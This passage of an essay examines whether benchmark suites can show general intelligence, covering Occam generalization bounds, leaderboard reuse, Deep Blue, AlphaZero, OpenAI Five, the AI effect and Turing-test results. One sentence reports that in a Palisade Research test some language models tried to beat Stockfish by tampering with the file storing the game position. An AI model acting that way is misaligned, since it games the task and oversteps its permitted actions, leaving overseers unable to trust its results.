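The proof requires tasks to be drawn independently at random, but few suites are built that way, because designers pick tasks that are interesting, easy to score or hard for current models. The value of m also depends on what the guarantee covers. Suppose that a suite has 10,000 questions, drawn at random from 57 school subjects. For new questions in those subjects, m is 10,000. For new subjects, m is at most 57, and the guarantee applies only if the designers also chose the subjects at random. A dispatcher with one short method per subject could therefore have an excellent guarantee for new questions in those subjects and none for new subjects.

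The guarantee also covers only the population that the tasks came from. If the longest option is always correct in a population of multiple-choice questions, a program of a few bits could get full marks by always picking it. The bound would correctly imply that the program will keep doing well on new questions from that population. But on questions where an option's length is unrelated to whether it is correct, the program would do no better than chance. So the bound excludes shortcuts that work only on the sample, but not shortcuts that work on the whole population.

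Another assumption is that nothing outside the L bits depends on the sampled tasks. Otherwise, someone who had read the tasks could invent a programming language in which a one-bit program prints all the answers. To prevent this, the testers have to fix the language, and any ready-made components they leave out of the bit count, before drawing the tasks.

If the whole system is fixed before the draw, its length stops mattering. There is then only one candidate program instead of 2^L, so step 2 of the proof drops out and the bound becomes ln(1/δ)/m. The difference is large, as these values for a perfect score at δ = 0.05 show:

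| System | Bound after 57 tasks | Bound after 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-bit program, chosen after seeing the tasks | 12.2 | 0.07 |
| Stored list, 2 bits per answer | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| System of any size, fixed before the draw | 0.05 | 0.0003 |

A test on 57 fresh tasks can therefore provide a guarantee for a model of any size that a test on 57 familiar tasks can't provide even for a 1,000-bit program. This is a strong argument for testing systems on new tasks rather than adding more tasks to a published suite.

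Finally, the bound is useful only where a short solution exists. If the tasks ask for the phone numbers of strangers, the shortest solution is roughly the phone directory, and an honest expert needs as many bits as a cheat. Tests of factual knowledge are partly like this. A generally intelligent system that knows a great deal may need too many bits for the bound to guarantee anything about it. A bound above 1 provides no evidence that the system is general, but it also gives no reason to think the system will fail.

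### Models with billions of parameters

Language models are very long programs. One with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 billion bits. If its developers had access to the tasks, the Occam bound would fall below 1 only after the model solved more than 11 billion of them, far more than any benchmark suite contains.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates the problem with a small GPT-style model. The bound is an upper limit on the average number of bits the model needs to encode each token (a word or piece of a word) of new text, so lower is better. Random guessing needs 15.62 bits. The bound for the ordinary model was 70.76, which is worse than random guessing and therefore "vacuous". The bound for a version trained to be highly compressible was 12.12. The ordinary model predicted text better, but describing it took too many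 bits for the bound to guarantee this.

One way around the problem is to count only what the developers changed. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies prompts, the instructions that developers write for a finished model, and notes that standard bounds on a model's weights are often vacuous. A 60-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 60 × 16.6 ≈ 1,000 bits. If developers choose a prompt by testing candidates on a sample of tasks, the earlier figures for a 1,000-bit program apply. The model adds nothing to L, as long as its training didn't depend on those tasks.

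Other researchers look for shorter descriptions of the model. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) starts from a classic Occam-type bound and tunes the amount of compression, since stronger compression shortens the description but makes the model less accurate. Qiu and colleagues avoid storing the weights. In their method, a "student" model generates candidate training texts for itself, and a "teacher" model trained on real data chooses among them. The code records only the teacher's choices. Anyone with these choices and the student's starting state can repeat the training and get an identical student. When the two models almost agree, each choice takes very few bits to record.

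For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, this method needs about 1 bit per parameter. The term L ln 2 / m is then about 0.69/20 ≈ 0.035 per training token, compared with 0.14 for weights stored at 4 bits each. Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models need fewer bits per parameter, so the guarantee improves with scale. It worsens when a model repeats its training data. In a run that repeated the same 100 million tokens many times, the bound was best after about one pass. After that, the code grew faster than the training error fell, as we would expect if the model had started to memorize.

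These results undermine the assumption that a billion-parameter model must be a giant lookup table. But they concern predicting text from the same source as the training data, where every token counts towards m. A benchmark suite has far fewer tasks than a training set has tokens. Even at 1 bit per parameter, a billion-parameter model would have to solve about 700 million tasks to bring the Occam bound below 1.

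In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) come closer to benchmark tasks. They took Qwen3.5-4B, a finished model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it further on problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They counted only the bits needed to describe the change to the model. To keep the change small, they trained a "teacher" with few restrictions, then trained a student with very few adjustable numbers to imitate it, and rounded those numbers to five levels. The student's update was on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

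With between 439,000 and 2.5 million problems per domain, Zhu and colleagues could guarantee an accuracy within 6–11% of what they measured. This guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's, so the training had taught it something that carried over to new problems. They acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the new problems come from a different source, unless someone has labelled examples from that source. The guarantee also requires the original model to be independent of the sampled problems. Their general-knowledge set includes published tests such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. If Qwen's earlier training included those questions, the uncounted part of the model may already contain some of the answers.

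### Reusing a test set

The guarantee for a system fixed before the questions are drawn covers only one use of the test. Developers who adjust a system in response to its score and resubmit it are using the test to choose among systems, even if they never see a question.

A simple attack shows how much a contestant can learn from scores alone. Suppose a leaderboard has 1,000 secret true-or-false questions, and a contestant submits 100 sheets of random answers. A typical sheet scores about 13 points above or below 500. The contestant reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 500, so all 100 are slightly better than chance, and then takes a majority vote on each question. The combined sheet will get about 60% right on average, although the contestant hasn't read any of the questions. It would do no better than chance on 1,000 new questions.

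The Occam bound accounts for this too. A score between 0 and 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so 100 scores carry about 1,000. Depending on the scores, the contestant could make any of about 2^1,000 final submissions, which is as much freedom as choosing a 1,000-bit program after seeing the tasks. The bound is then about 0.70 even for a perfect score on the 1,000 questions, compared with 0.003 for a system submitted once.

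Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a remedy in *The Ladder* (2015). Their leaderboard announces a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is one percentage point, the announced score can improve at most 100 times, however many times the contestant submits. In the attack above, nearly all the random sheets would get the same reply, so the contestant couldn't tell which ones to reverse.

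Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described a related method in *The reusable holdout* (2015), for analysts who have their own training data and want to check their findings on a hidden set. An algorithm compares the results on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training result, which the analyst already had. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden result with random noise added, and it stops answering after a limited number of such cases. The analyst learns when a finding fails to generalize but little about individual items in the hidden set.

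Both methods protect a test only while its questions stay secret, because developers can score their systems on a published suite as often as they like.

### No free lunch

Each of these guarantees applies to a particular population of tasks, and we can't determine the right population by mathematics alone. David Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorem (1996) is a proof that no learning method does better than any other on unseen cases when we average over all possible tasks with equal weight.

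Suppose a task is a way of labelling four pictures with 0 or 1, so that there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tasks. A learner sees the correct labels of three pictures and has to predict the fourth. For any three labels, exactly two of the 16 tasks fit, and they disagree about the fourth picture. Any prediction is therefore right on one of the two tasks and wrong on the other, so every method averages 50% across the 16 tasks, whether it prefers simple patterns, prefers complicated ones or tosses a coin.

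This is consistent with the Occam bound. If the correct answers to 10,000 yes-or-no tasks are random, the chance that at least one 1,000-bit program gets them all right is at most 2^1,000/2^10,000, or 2^−9,000, so there is almost never a short program to apply the bound to. If a short program does solve 10,000 sampled tasks, that is overwhelming evidence that the population has a pattern.

People can learn because the tasks they meet are a tiny, highly patterned part of all possible tasks. Anyone who claims that a system is general therefore has to specify, at least roughly, which tasks the claim covers and how much each counts. "Tasks people do for a living" and "tasks a person could learn in an afternoon" are both reasonable choices, and a system could be strong on one and weak on the other.

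General intelligence, as defined at the start, also includes tasks nobody has prepared for, some of which don't exist yet. Testers can't randomly sample these tasks. The closest they can come is to have someone else invent tasks after the system is finished. Even then, the mathematics applies only to further tasks of the kind those inventors would think of.

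## Chess engines and other game-playing machines as case histories

For much of the twentieth century, chess looked like a task no narrow machine could master. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". If they were right, success at chess alone would be enough to rule out shortcuts, making a suite of tasks unnecessary.

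Newell's best-known passage on chess comes from *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), where he complained that psychologists ran small experiments that never added up to a theory of the mind. One of his remedies was to study a single complex task in full, and he suggested chess. He listed the abilities it involves, which include reasoning, search, perception, memory, planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, including study from books. To the objection that chess leaves out much of mental life, he replied that "no task is universal". Chollet quotes this list as a sign that researchers expected a chess machine to need the same abilities. Many did, but Newell was describing human players.

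In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that they wouldn't be exclusively chess programs. He wrote that they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and that one might turn down a game with the words "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis considers this prediction thoroughly disproved. Davis was writing after Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue, in 1996, but it was already clear to him that a program with no capacity for learning could beat almost anyone.

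### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue searched through its possible moves, the replies to each, the answers to those replies and so on, and then scored the positions it reached. It worked backwards from these scores on the assumption that each side would pick its best move. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a complete search of three moves by each side covers 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, positions.

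Chess programs avoid most of this work by pruning. Suppose move A guarantees at least an even position, while the first reply to move B wins the program's queen for nothing. The program can reject B without examining the other replies, because the opponent already has one that makes B worse than A. In the best case, pruning cuts the search from 35⁶ positions to about 2 × 35³, or 86,000. The program can then search about twice as far ahead with the same effort.

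The 1997 machine combined this search with a great deal of chess-specific engineering:

- Its 480 special-purpose chips together examined between 100 and 200 million positions per second. The rules of chess were part of the circuits, so the chips couldn't play even draughts.
- An evaluation function scored each position by adding up thousands of weighted features, such as material, pawn structure and the safety of the king. With invented weights, an extra rook might add 5 points and an exposed king subtract 1.5, for a total of 3.5. The designers tuned the weights with help from grandmasters, and the features mean nothing outside chess.
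- An opening book held prepared moves for about 4,000 positions, backed by statistics from 700,000 games between strong players.
- Endgame tables listed the correct result for every position with five or fewer pieces. They were a small, real version of Block's lookup table.

Only the search method would have been useful elsewhere. It suits any two-player game with known rules and no hidden information, and the best programs for shogi, or Japanese chess, also relied on it. But people had to rebuild the rest of the program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) observes that such systems don't generalize to other problems "without significant human effort".

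Deep Blue couldn't even answer questions about chess. One of Davis's examples is whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. Anyone who knows that bishops move diagonally can work out that it won't, but Deep Blue could only produce its next move.

### McDermott's defence

Three days after Deep Blue's victory, Drew McDermott argued in *The New York Times* that people were dismissing the machine for the wrong reason. The AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati sent a class the long version (*Is DeepBlue intelligent?*, 2009). In it, McDermott admits he had told students a year earlier that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. He agrees that Deep Blue is "not actually intelligent" because it is so narrow. It could win a game but couldn't recognize a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won.

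Other commentators had complained that Deep Blue searched without understanding. McDermott answers that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as the firing of single neurons. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. To the grandmaster, the right position just seems to come to mind. A computer using the same method would look laborious, because we could watch it check all 10,000. McDermott therefore calls Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent. He compares denying that it thinks about chess to denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

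This is a good answer to the complaint about blind search, but the argument about fixed suites rests only on Deep Blue's narrowness, which McDermott concedes. Hofstadter's later objection is also separate from that argument. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes him as saying "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" His reason was that its play revealed nothing about how Kasparov understands a board. That is a reason for psychologists to lose interest in Deep Blue, but a machine could be generally intelligent without working as people do.

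### AlphaZero: one method, three specialists

Twenty years after Deep Blue, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves and the rules. It has a neural network that takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability p for each legal move, and the other is a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search uses both to decide which lines to explore, and then assigns its own probabilities π to the moves. These are usually better than p because the search has looked ahead. When the game ends with result z, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce

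(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty that discourages large weights.

The first term measures how wrong the forecast was. If v was 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities were from those of the search. If the search gave two moves 0.9 and 0.1 and the network gave them 0.5 each, this term is 0.69. It would be 0.33 if the network had agreed with the search. As the network improves, the search that starts from its guesses improves too, and the network then learns from that better search.

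Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in 100-game matches at chess, shogi and Go. It beat Stockfish, the leading chess engine, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It beat Elmo, a champion shogi program, by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws, and an earlier DeepMind Go program by 60 to 40. In chess it examined 80,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its learned evaluation of positions made up for a much smaller search.

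Silver and colleagues used the same network design and nearly all the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so the copy that played chess had never learned Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong. That description fits the learning method, but each trained network was as specialized as Deep Blue.

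### OpenAI Five and its public trial

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities, and a team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, also learned by playing against itself. It played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who played eight hours a day for ten years would accumulate a little over three years of play. The program is an especially clear case of skill gained through large amounts of data. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, team OG, by two games to none.

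OpenAI's Dota 2 program played a restricted version of the game. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), it could handle 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written rules made some of its decisions, such as the order in which to buy items. Since no hero can appear twice in a game, 17 heroes allow about 4.9 million match-ups between two teams, while 117 allow about 22 quadrillion. OpenAI also trained the program with up to 25 heroes. After several weeks, it played the new ones at about the level of the top 5% of players, still below professional standard.

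OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days to find out whether anyone could exploit it, and the program won 7,215 of 7,257 games. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play began, but it won 99% of the rest. Chollet calls the program very brittle because players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days, but these results suggest it was less brittle than that.

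Only 29 of the 3,193 teams beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot, and few of their members were ordinary amateurs. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives the 115 winning players an average rating of 6,500, when about 5,000 is enough to be in the top 5%. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the first winners were a professional team from Thailand. One team found a reliable method and won ten games in a row by "split-pushing", or spreading out to attack several parts of the map at once.

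An earlier OpenAI program for one-on-one games was easier to fool than OpenAI Five. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes how players confused it by luring crowds of computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them, a situation very different from anything in its training. OpenAI Five also showed a little transfer. It had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, yet it could play alongside people without further training, which surprised its developers. Its restriction to one game and 17 heroes is better evidence that it was narrow.

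### A general method whose products are narrow

Chollet distinguishes between a training method and the network it produces. Whether AlphaZero and OpenAI Five support the argument about fixed benchmark suites depends on which of the two we assess.

A benchmark tests the trained network rather than the method that produced it, so each of these networks is another system that mastered a task without general intelligence. The training methods also make such systems easier to build. Deep Blue and its predecessors took more than a decade of work on one game, while AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, although it used about 5,000 of Google's AI chips. If a suite consisted of 57 board games and each needed a day on that hardware, builders could train 57 specialists in two months and add a dispatcher to select the right one for each game. This weakens the argument that broad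 suites are safe from this approach because building a separate solver for every task would take too many resources.

The saving applies only to some tasks. Berner and colleagues expect their approach to work for any two-team contest that developers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once, but few jobs meet those conditions.

There is real evidence of generality in the method itself. DeepMind devised it for Go, and with minor changes it also worked for chess and shogi. In 2019 Chollet knew of no use for it outside board games, but DeepMind has since adapted it to find faster ways of multiplying matrices (AlphaTensor, 2022) and to prove mathematical olympiad problems (AlphaProof, 2024). Each time, though, much of the flexibility came from the researchers, who had to recast the problem as a kind of game, with legal moves and a score, and then train a new network.

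### General ability without a champion's chess

People show that general intelligence doesn't require top chess skill. Almost anyone who can hold down a job and bring up children would lose to Stockfish, as would the world champion.

Language models were another example in 2025. In August of that year the website Kaggle held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models, and OpenAI's o3 won the final against xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none. The former world champion Magnus Carlsen, who commentated, put o3's play at a rating of about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. Leading engines have ratings of about 3,500. In the Elo system, a player who is D points weaker can expect to score

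1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game. For D = 2,300 this is about two points in a million games. The figure is rough, because human and engine ratings come from different pools of players, but the gap was enormous.

The same year, Palisade Research told several language models to beat Stockfish and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. Some, including OpenAI's o1-preview, tried to win by tampering with the file that stored the position.

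Models have improved too much since then for these results to show how well the models of late 2026 play. Any new comparison would also have to specify which tools are allowed, because a model that can write and run code could build a chess engine and play its moves. The model would then be using general ability to produce a narrow skill, much as IBM's engineers did.

Mastery of chess and general intelligence do not imply each other. Deep Blue mastered chess without being generally intelligent, while most people and the models of 2025 had some general intelligence but were not chess masters.

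### Tasks that seemed to require general intelligence

Researchers call a task "AI-complete" if they believe that only a generally intelligent system could do it. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete". Mathematicians have proved that a fast method for any one NP-complete problem would yield fast methods for all the others, because each can be translated into the rest. Erik Mueller claimed in a 1987 dissertation that solving any one AI-complete problem would likewise solve them all. But nobody has proved that a program for understanding photographs could be turned into one for translating novels. Calling a task AI-complete is therefore still a matter of belief, and some of these beliefs turned out to be wrong.

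The table includes tasks that researchers called AI-complete. It also includes chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which people informally expected to need general intelligence.

| Task | What first did it well |
|---|---|
| Chess at world-champion level | Deep Blue (1997), a machine for chess alone |
| *Jeopardy!* | IBM's Watson (2011), a question-answering system built for the show |
| Recognizing objects in photographs | Networks trained on labelled photographs (2010s) |
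| Reading the distorted letters that websites used to keep bots out | Programs for recognizing text (2010s) |
| Translating everyday text | Networks trained only to translate (from about 2016), which language models later joined |
| Winograd schemas | Language models trained on broad collections of text (2019) |
| Open-ended conversation | Large language models (2020s) |

Narrow systems often mastered a narrower task than the one said to require general intelligence. Computer vision includes working out what a dog in a photograph is about to do, so a network that only labels the dog correctly hasn't solved it. The success of such networks refuted the claim that the benchmark task of labelling photographs requires general intelligence, but the same claim about vision as a whole could still be true.

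Narrow methods took longer to succeed on Winograd schemas. Levesque, who devised the argument about adding twenty numbers, proposed the schemas with Davis and Leora Morgenstern as an alternative to the Turing test. In a typical one, the test-taker reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and must say what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle the answer, so the test-taker seems to need common sense about objects and containers.

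In a 2016 contest, the best program answered 58% of a preliminary set of pronoun questions correctly. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2, trained only to predict text from the web, got about 71% on a standard set of 273 such questions. Later that year the language model RoBERTa reached 90% after additional training on tens of thousands of similar puzzles. Mastering the test took broad training but not general intelligence, since RoBERTa was good at filling gaps in sentences but couldn't hold a conversation.

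### Which cases people remember

A 2014 forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, suggests why specialised systems mastered so many of these tasks. Suppose an AI's social, spatial and scientific abilities are each rated from 0 to 100, and that scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort to achieve. A builder who needs only the first ability will choose the third system. Even if we measure overall power by multiplying the three scores, which rewards balance, the specialist scores highest, with 2,500 against 1,000 and 2,000. These numbers are invented, but anyone who wants to win at one game does have an incentive to build a specialist.

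The post also argues that people should think general intelligence less feasible than they did in 1956, because AI had made great progress in narrow areas but very little towards general intelligence. Language models have since shown how risky that inference was. The record up to 2014 depended on what builders had tried and could afford, as well as on what was possible.

Selection affects the famous cases in other ways too. Developers chose chess, Go and Dota 2 partly because a computer can run the game and score the result, and shortcuts work best under those conditions. Deep Blue is also famous because it surprised people, whereas the many failed attempts to build a specialist machine rarely become well known. In the 1980s, expert systems, which applied rules written by human experts, could handle simple versions of hard problems. When builders extended them to messier situations, they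 failed on cases that the rules did not cover. The early Winograd programs are another example.

None of this affects the case against the claim that mastering chess requires general intelligence, because Deep Blue is a counterexample and one is enough. But we can't conclude from the table that narrow systems can master five-sevenths of such tasks, because nobody chose the seven at random. Each row also covers only one task, so we can't use the table to estimate how likely a narrow system is to master a broad suite, which is the probability we need for Bayes' rule. To estimate that fairly, we would need a list of suites that experts drew up before anyone knew the outcomes, and we would have to track every suite on it, including those that no narrow system ever mastered.

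## The AI effect: bias or correction

The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Many people did this with chess, photo labelling and Winograd schemas after narrow machines mastered them. People who complain about the effect often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. If they are right, the argument about fixed suites could be an excuse to dismiss any machine, because whatever suite it masters, somebody can decide afterwards that the tasks never required intelligence.

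### The sayings and their wording

In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, a "chorus of critics" answered that this wasn't thinking. She also noticed that other fields absorbed AI's successes, which left AI researchers with the problems they hadn't solved.

The computer scientist Larry Tesler offered a shorter version, which Hofstadter printed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". In his online *CV*, Tesler corrects the wording of his remark, made in about 1970, to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

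Hofstadter's wording can be read as a remark about the label "AI". Software that reads printed text lost that label when it became reliable, but this change in usage is not evidence about intelligence. Companies now put the label on almost anything. Tesler's own wording is about intelligence itself. He explains that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

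The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a slightly different complaint to *Wired* in 2002. He said that every time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops being magical and people say "Oh, that's just a computation." In Brooks's version, people change their minds because they have learned how the machine does something, whereas in Tesler's the machine's success is enough.

Alan Turing had made Brooks's point in 1948, in a passage quoted in Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same object is intelligent because only one of them had worked out its rules.

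Turing then described an experiment in which a poor chess player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine", a set of rules that somebody carries out by hand. The player may find it hard to tell which. This was the first version of the Turing test. In a 1952 radio discussion he added that once we can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we regard the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

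The difference between Tesler's version and Turing's matters for large neural networks, which researchers understand only in part. We would expect people to dismiss these networks as readily as Deep Blue if success alone changes their minds, as in Tesler's version, but to hesitate if they first need an explanation, as in Turing's. "It's just pattern matching" sounds like an explanation, but it doesn't meet Turing's condition because nobody can use it to predict what a model will do next.

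### Protecting human uniqueness or correcting a proxy

People may stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it because they want to keep intelligence for themselves, which would make the AI effect a bias. The psychologist Benoît Monin takes roughly this view. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports his observation that people dismissed each advance as only mimicry and pattern matching, although people also learn by imitation and rely on faulty shortcuts.

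The other reading is that the task was only ever a proxy for intelligence, and a narrow solution showed that it was a poor one. Similarly, a low resting pulse is a sign of fitness in most people, but beta blockers lower the pulse without making anybody fitter. A doctor who disregards the low pulse of a patient on beta blockers hasn't changed the standard for fitness. Likewise, skill at chess is a sign of general ability in people, who have to learn the game, but not in a machine built to play it. Hofstadter, as quoted by Quotewise, wrote that it sometimes seems as though each step towards AI produces nothing that everyone agrees is intelligence and "merely reveals what real intelligence is not".

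Bayes' rule shows why learning how a machine works can justify changing our verdict on it. Suppose that a machine has a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, and that a generally intelligent machine has a 90% chance of mastering chess. In 1970 someone might have given a machine without general intelligence a 5% chance. Mastering chess would then have raised the probability of general intelligence from 10% to 67%. After reading how Deep Blue worked, the same person might give a machine without general intelligence a 90% chance too, and mastering chess would leave the probability at 10%.

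Revising the view that chess requires intelligence is legitimate because the revision rests on what we know about Deep Blue's design. It would be circular to argue that chess doesn't require intelligence because a machine won at it and machines aren't intelligent. Someone could use the same argument against a machine that was generally intelligent.

Proudfoot argues that Turing considered intelligence an "emotional concept", one whose application depends partly on how observers respond. This interpretation makes it harder to call the AI effect either a bias or a correction, since there would be no observer-independent fact about intelligence for people to deny or discover. That may be true of the everyday word, but the dispute about fixed suites remains, because whether a system can do tasks that neither it nor its developers prepared for doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it.

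### What the psychological experiments measured

In *The AI Effect* (2023), Santoro and Monin tested for the effect in five studies with 5,111 participants. They listed 20 human attributes. Ten were abilities that AI shares, such as using logic, using language and recognizing faces. The other ten were distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and having relationships. Most of the 200 people they surveyed agreed with this split.

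About 800 people then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. Simmons reports that Santoro and Monin had also expected these readers to rate the shared attributes lower, but they didn't. In a later study, a brief mention of AI progress was enough to raise the ratings of the distinctive attributes.

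Santoro and Monin's participants valued logic and language as much as before and gave more weight to other things, whereas Tesler's critics demote whatever a machine can do. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that they collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They leave open whether people who routinely use such models still react this way.

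*Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (Cha, Baek and colleagues, 2020) had found a similar shift earlier. It began with an AI's defeat of a human Go champion, which people experienced as a threat to human rationality. Participants prompted to compare humans with machines tended to rate qualities such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, did find a demotion. Across three experiments, they asked 920 Chinese participants about "agency", meaning capacities such as planning, communication and thought. In the first, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, 80 read that robots were still primitive, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and 80 read nothing. All rated agency on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for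 humans).

| Text about robots | Average rating of agency |
|---|---|
| High agency | 4.65 |
| No text | 5.01 |
| Low agency | 5.20 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 0.59 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. A second experiment, with 350 people, produced a gap of about 0.48. The text did not change how essential people in either group thought feelings and personality were. This pattern is the reverse of what Santoro and Monin found. Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier researchers asked about abilities that people had long associated with machines, such as computation and detecting sounds, so ratings of them had little room to fall.

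A simpler explanation may be that the rating scale compares humans with robots. Someone who learns that ChatGPT can plan and communicate might move their rating towards robots without changing their view of people.

Xu and colleagues' third experiment came closest to separating bias from learning. All 330 participants read about progress in robotics. Half then read that robots' behaviour was enough to establish humanlike agency, while the other half read that it wasn't, because the mechanisms behind it were fundamentally different. The first group felt a greater threat to human distinctiveness and rated agency as less essential to humans, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the two texts also made different factual claims about robots, and an unbiased reader who believed them would respond in the same direction.

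People don't always defend human uniqueness. In Kim and McGill's *AI-induced dehumanization*, participants who met machines with social and emotional abilities attributed a humanlike mind to them, then judged real people as less human. The effect weakened when the machines also had abilities no human has.

None of these results shows whether people are biased when they stop saying that a task requires intelligence. The researchers mainly asked what makes us human, and a sense of humour could be essential to that without being a better sign of intelligence than logic. A more direct experiment would tell all participants about the same achievement, such as a machine passing a law exam. Half would learn that its builders prepared it only for that exam, and half that it also copes with subjects nobody prepared it for. If people are protecting human uniqueness, both groups should think less of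 the exam as a sign of intelligence, but if they are correcting a proxy, only the first group should.

### Telling a correction from an excuse

Without such an experiment, we can still examine individual changes of standard. Three questions help.

**Was the objection stated before the success?** An objection published before a result can't have been invented to explain that result away. An objection raised afterwards may still be right, but it needs separate support, much as a hypothesis formed after seeing the data needs new data.

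**Would the new standard be applied to people?** If critics require that a machine never make a silly mistake, no person would meet that standard. Critics can, however, require the same abilities of people and machines while accepting different evidence for them. For example, we can infer a chess master's wider abilities from the way people learn chess, but ask a machine to demonstrate those abilities directly.

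**Does the system fail nearby tasks?** Nearby tasks are those that a person with the same skill could normally do. Critics should name them before testing, because anyone who searches long enough will find something that a given system or person can't do.

A good answer to the first question only removes the suspicion that the objection is an excuse. The answer to the third should count most because it is evidence about the machine itself.

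### Chess in 1997

In 1950, before any computer could play a full game well, Claude Shannon wrote that a skilful chess program would force us either to accept mechanized thinking or to "further restrict our concept of thinking". Many people did the latter, but some of their reasons predated Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov. Newell had warned in 1973 that no single task was universal. Hofstadter, who had once expected a champion chess program to be generally intelligent, publicly changed his mind in February 1996, just after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he told *The New York Times*. He added that Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but that chess allowed a machine to bypass deep thinking.

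Hofstadter gave his reason 15 months before the machine won a match, though only after chess programs had become strong. He also had to give up one of his own predictions, so his reasoning seems more like learning than self-protection.

By the same standard, we wouldn't call a person generally intelligent if they played brilliant chess but could learn nothing else. Deep Blue couldn't even do closely related tasks, such as playing draughts or answering simple questions about bishops. Withdrawing the inference from chess to general intelligence was therefore a correction. It would be an overcorrection to claim that skill at chess is no evidence of a human player's other abilities.

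### The Turing test after GPT-4.5

In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that a language model had passed a standard Turing test. Dolan (2026) describes their method in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen ran the test with 126 students and then with 158 people recruited online. They gave some of the models a "persona" prompt with instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang.

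| System | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

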